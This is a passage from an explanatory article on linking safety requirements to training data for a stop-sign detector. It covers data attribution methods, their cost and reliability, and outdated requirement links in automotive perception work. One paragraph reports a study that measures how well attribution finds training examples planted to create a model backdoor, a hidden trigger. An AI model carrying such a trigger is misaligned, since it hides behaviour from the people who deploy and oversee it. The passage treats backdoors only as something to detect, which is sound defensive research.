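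| Effect on the model | Recall at 60 to 80 metres: 81% without these images, 96% with them |
| Check again if | Speed limit, brakes, camera or detector changes |

Few projects seem to record the effect on the model, but that entry is the nearest equivalent to a link from a requirement to code. The assumptions can also involve other parts of the system. Pai says that the image preparation stage or the wider architecture must ensure that the detector receives only the kinds of input the team considered during development. If a data requirement excludes heavy rain, its record should therefore name the component that stops images of heavy rain from reaching the detector.

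Some data requirements won't come from a single safety requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues link safety requirements to the data, but they also derive requirements from general properties such as integrity and independence. A rule that training and test sets share no signs supports every performance claim, so it is reasonable to link it to all of them. The record should still give the reason for the rule, which is that a detector could otherwise pass its tests by recognising signs from the training set.

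### Looking for the link from data to model

To fill in the effect on the model, a team needs to know how the model would have behaved with different training data. Data attribution methods try to estimate this. *CUPID* (2025) describes their aim as relating a model's behaviour to its training data, so that people can ask how a prediction would change without a particular sample. It uses such a method to choose training data for robots.

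The most direct way to measure a sample's effect on the model is to remove the sample, retrain and compare the results. An influence function estimates this effect without retraining. Each training image has a weight, which is 1 if the image counts normally and 0 if it is absent. The method calculates how quickly one output, such as the detector's score for a certain stop sign, would change if each weight moved slightly away from 1. It then assumes that this slope stays the same until the weight reaches 0. If three images have slopes of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.005, removing all three should lower the score by 0.025.

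Earlier methods only roughly approximated the slopes for deep networks. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates them exactly by working backwards through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and comparing the predicted losses with those of retrained models. For an image classifier, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

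These results hold for a single fixed training run. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the starting parameters and the order of the data the same, so that only the data can change the model. Their method also needs training to be smooth, which means that a small change in the weights changes the slopes only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, although developers can often build a similar one that is. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also finds that whether attribution is valid depends on the training recipe.

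A fixed run suits an accident investigation, in which engineers want to know why *this* detector missed a sign. A data requirement has to be useful for models that nobody has trained yet, and their random seeds will differ. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much the seed matters. They trained models repeatedly on random halves of a data set and compared the variance caused by retraining with the variance caused by changing the half. (The last column follows from their ratios.)

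| Model and data | Variance from retraining ÷ variance from the data | Share of the variance due to the data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 23% |
| BERT, questions and answers | 0.19 | 84% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 72% |

For a typical test image, more than three quarters of the variation in the image classifier's output did not depend on which half of the data it was trained on. The language models varied less, perhaps because each run started from the same pretrained parameters, while the image classifier started from random ones. Two random halves also contain much the same mix of images, so removing every picture of fog could make a larger difference than swapping one half for another.

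The randomness makes attribution expensive to check. If λ is the ratio in the table and a team averages *R* retrained models for each subset, even a perfect method can reach a correlation of only

1 ÷ √(1 + λ ÷ *R*).

For the image classifier, the ceiling is 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. A correction for this by Vary and colleagues reduced the retrainings needed to reproduce a standard five-seed evaluation by a factor of two to five. Their CIFAR-10 collection still contains 12,000 trained models, 40 for each of 300 subsets. For large language models, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes checking by retraining as computationally prohibitive and offers a benchmark with known answers instead.

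The exact method also takes a lot of computation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that it needs a separate calculation through the whole of training for each output. Each calculation covers every possible subset of the training data, but only for one test result, so a team tracing 12,000 test frames would need 12,000 calculations or an approximation.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution* (2026) warns that users currently cannot tell how large the approximation error is for their own training run, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the result. One cause of this error is a mismatch between the formula and the real training, for example when the formula assumes a different optimiser or learning rate.

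Attribution results also depend on which model output is traced. *Which Influence Are We Estimating* (2026) tests whether attribution can find the training examples that planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour. Methods are scored by the probability that a planted example ranks above an ordinary one, so random ranking scores about 0.5. One method scored 0.45 when it traced the loss on the model's whole response and 0.73 when it traced the margin between possible answers. Similarly, tracing a stop sign detector's confidence score might give a team a different list of images from tracing the position of the box. SR1 concerns detection and SR3 concerns location, so each would need its own analysis.

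Even perfect attribution would show which training images mattered, but not which features in them. The detector discussed earlier recognises stop signs by the white line on the road. When it misses a sign on a new road without paint, the most influential training images may all be correctly labelled pictures of stop signs that meet every data requirement. An engineer would have to look at them and notice that they all show a line. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* found that the evidence in a document is often concentrated in a few words, and that scoring those words separately raised recall of relevant documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. A method that scored regions of an image might reveal the white line, but these results are for language models.

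A more practical use would be to group images by the data requirement they were collected to meet. A team could add up the influence of all the images of red advertising boards, for example, and estimate how many false alarms they prevent. If the estimate were close to zero, the requirement might be unnecessary, or the images might be unsuitable. This goes beyond the random 1% removals that Ilyas and Engstrom tested, so the team should confirm the estimate by retraining. For a small detector, the team could skip attribution, train ten models with the advertising-board images and ten without them, and record the measured effect.

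### Links that go out of date

A correct link can become wrong when the camera, the data or the model changes. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers about changing requirements for automotive perception. They use "requirements debt" to mean the accumulation of incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements that will need fixing later.

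They describe several ways this debt builds up. Developers retrain a model, and the written requirements no longer match what it does. A new sensor changes the resolution or field of view, but teams do not update all the design and test documents. Countries adjust their safety tests, so a company has to maintain several versions of the same requirements. One machine-learning engineer said that a drop in performance had to be "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". Without links to hazards, a team has little basis for deciding whether the improvement matters more than the drop.

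The distance requirement recorded above depends on the camera's focal length. If the manufacturer replaces the camera with one whose focal length is 1,500 pixels, every stop sign appears 1.5 times as wide as before. The old images still show signs at 80 metres, so a matrix of crosses would look as complete as it did before the change. The fuller record lists the focal length as an assumption and a change of camera as a reason to check again.

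Saeeda and Abraham recommend a debt register that lists pending rechecks and compliance gaps, along with version numbers that connect requirements, data and models. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) calls for similar evidence: a traceability matrix, change logs, a version history and a "health report" on the state of the requirements and their links. When somebody releases a new version of the data, a program can mark every link to the old version as unchecked, but a person still has to decide whether the reason for each link holds.

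The interviews do not show how often links go out of date or whether registers help. Saeeda and Abraham asked about changing requirements and identified the kinds of debt when they analysed the answers. None of the quotations they print describes an outdated link between a requirement and a data set. Their recommendations are sensible, but to test them a company would have to apply them on a real project and count how many outdated links they catch before a model is released.
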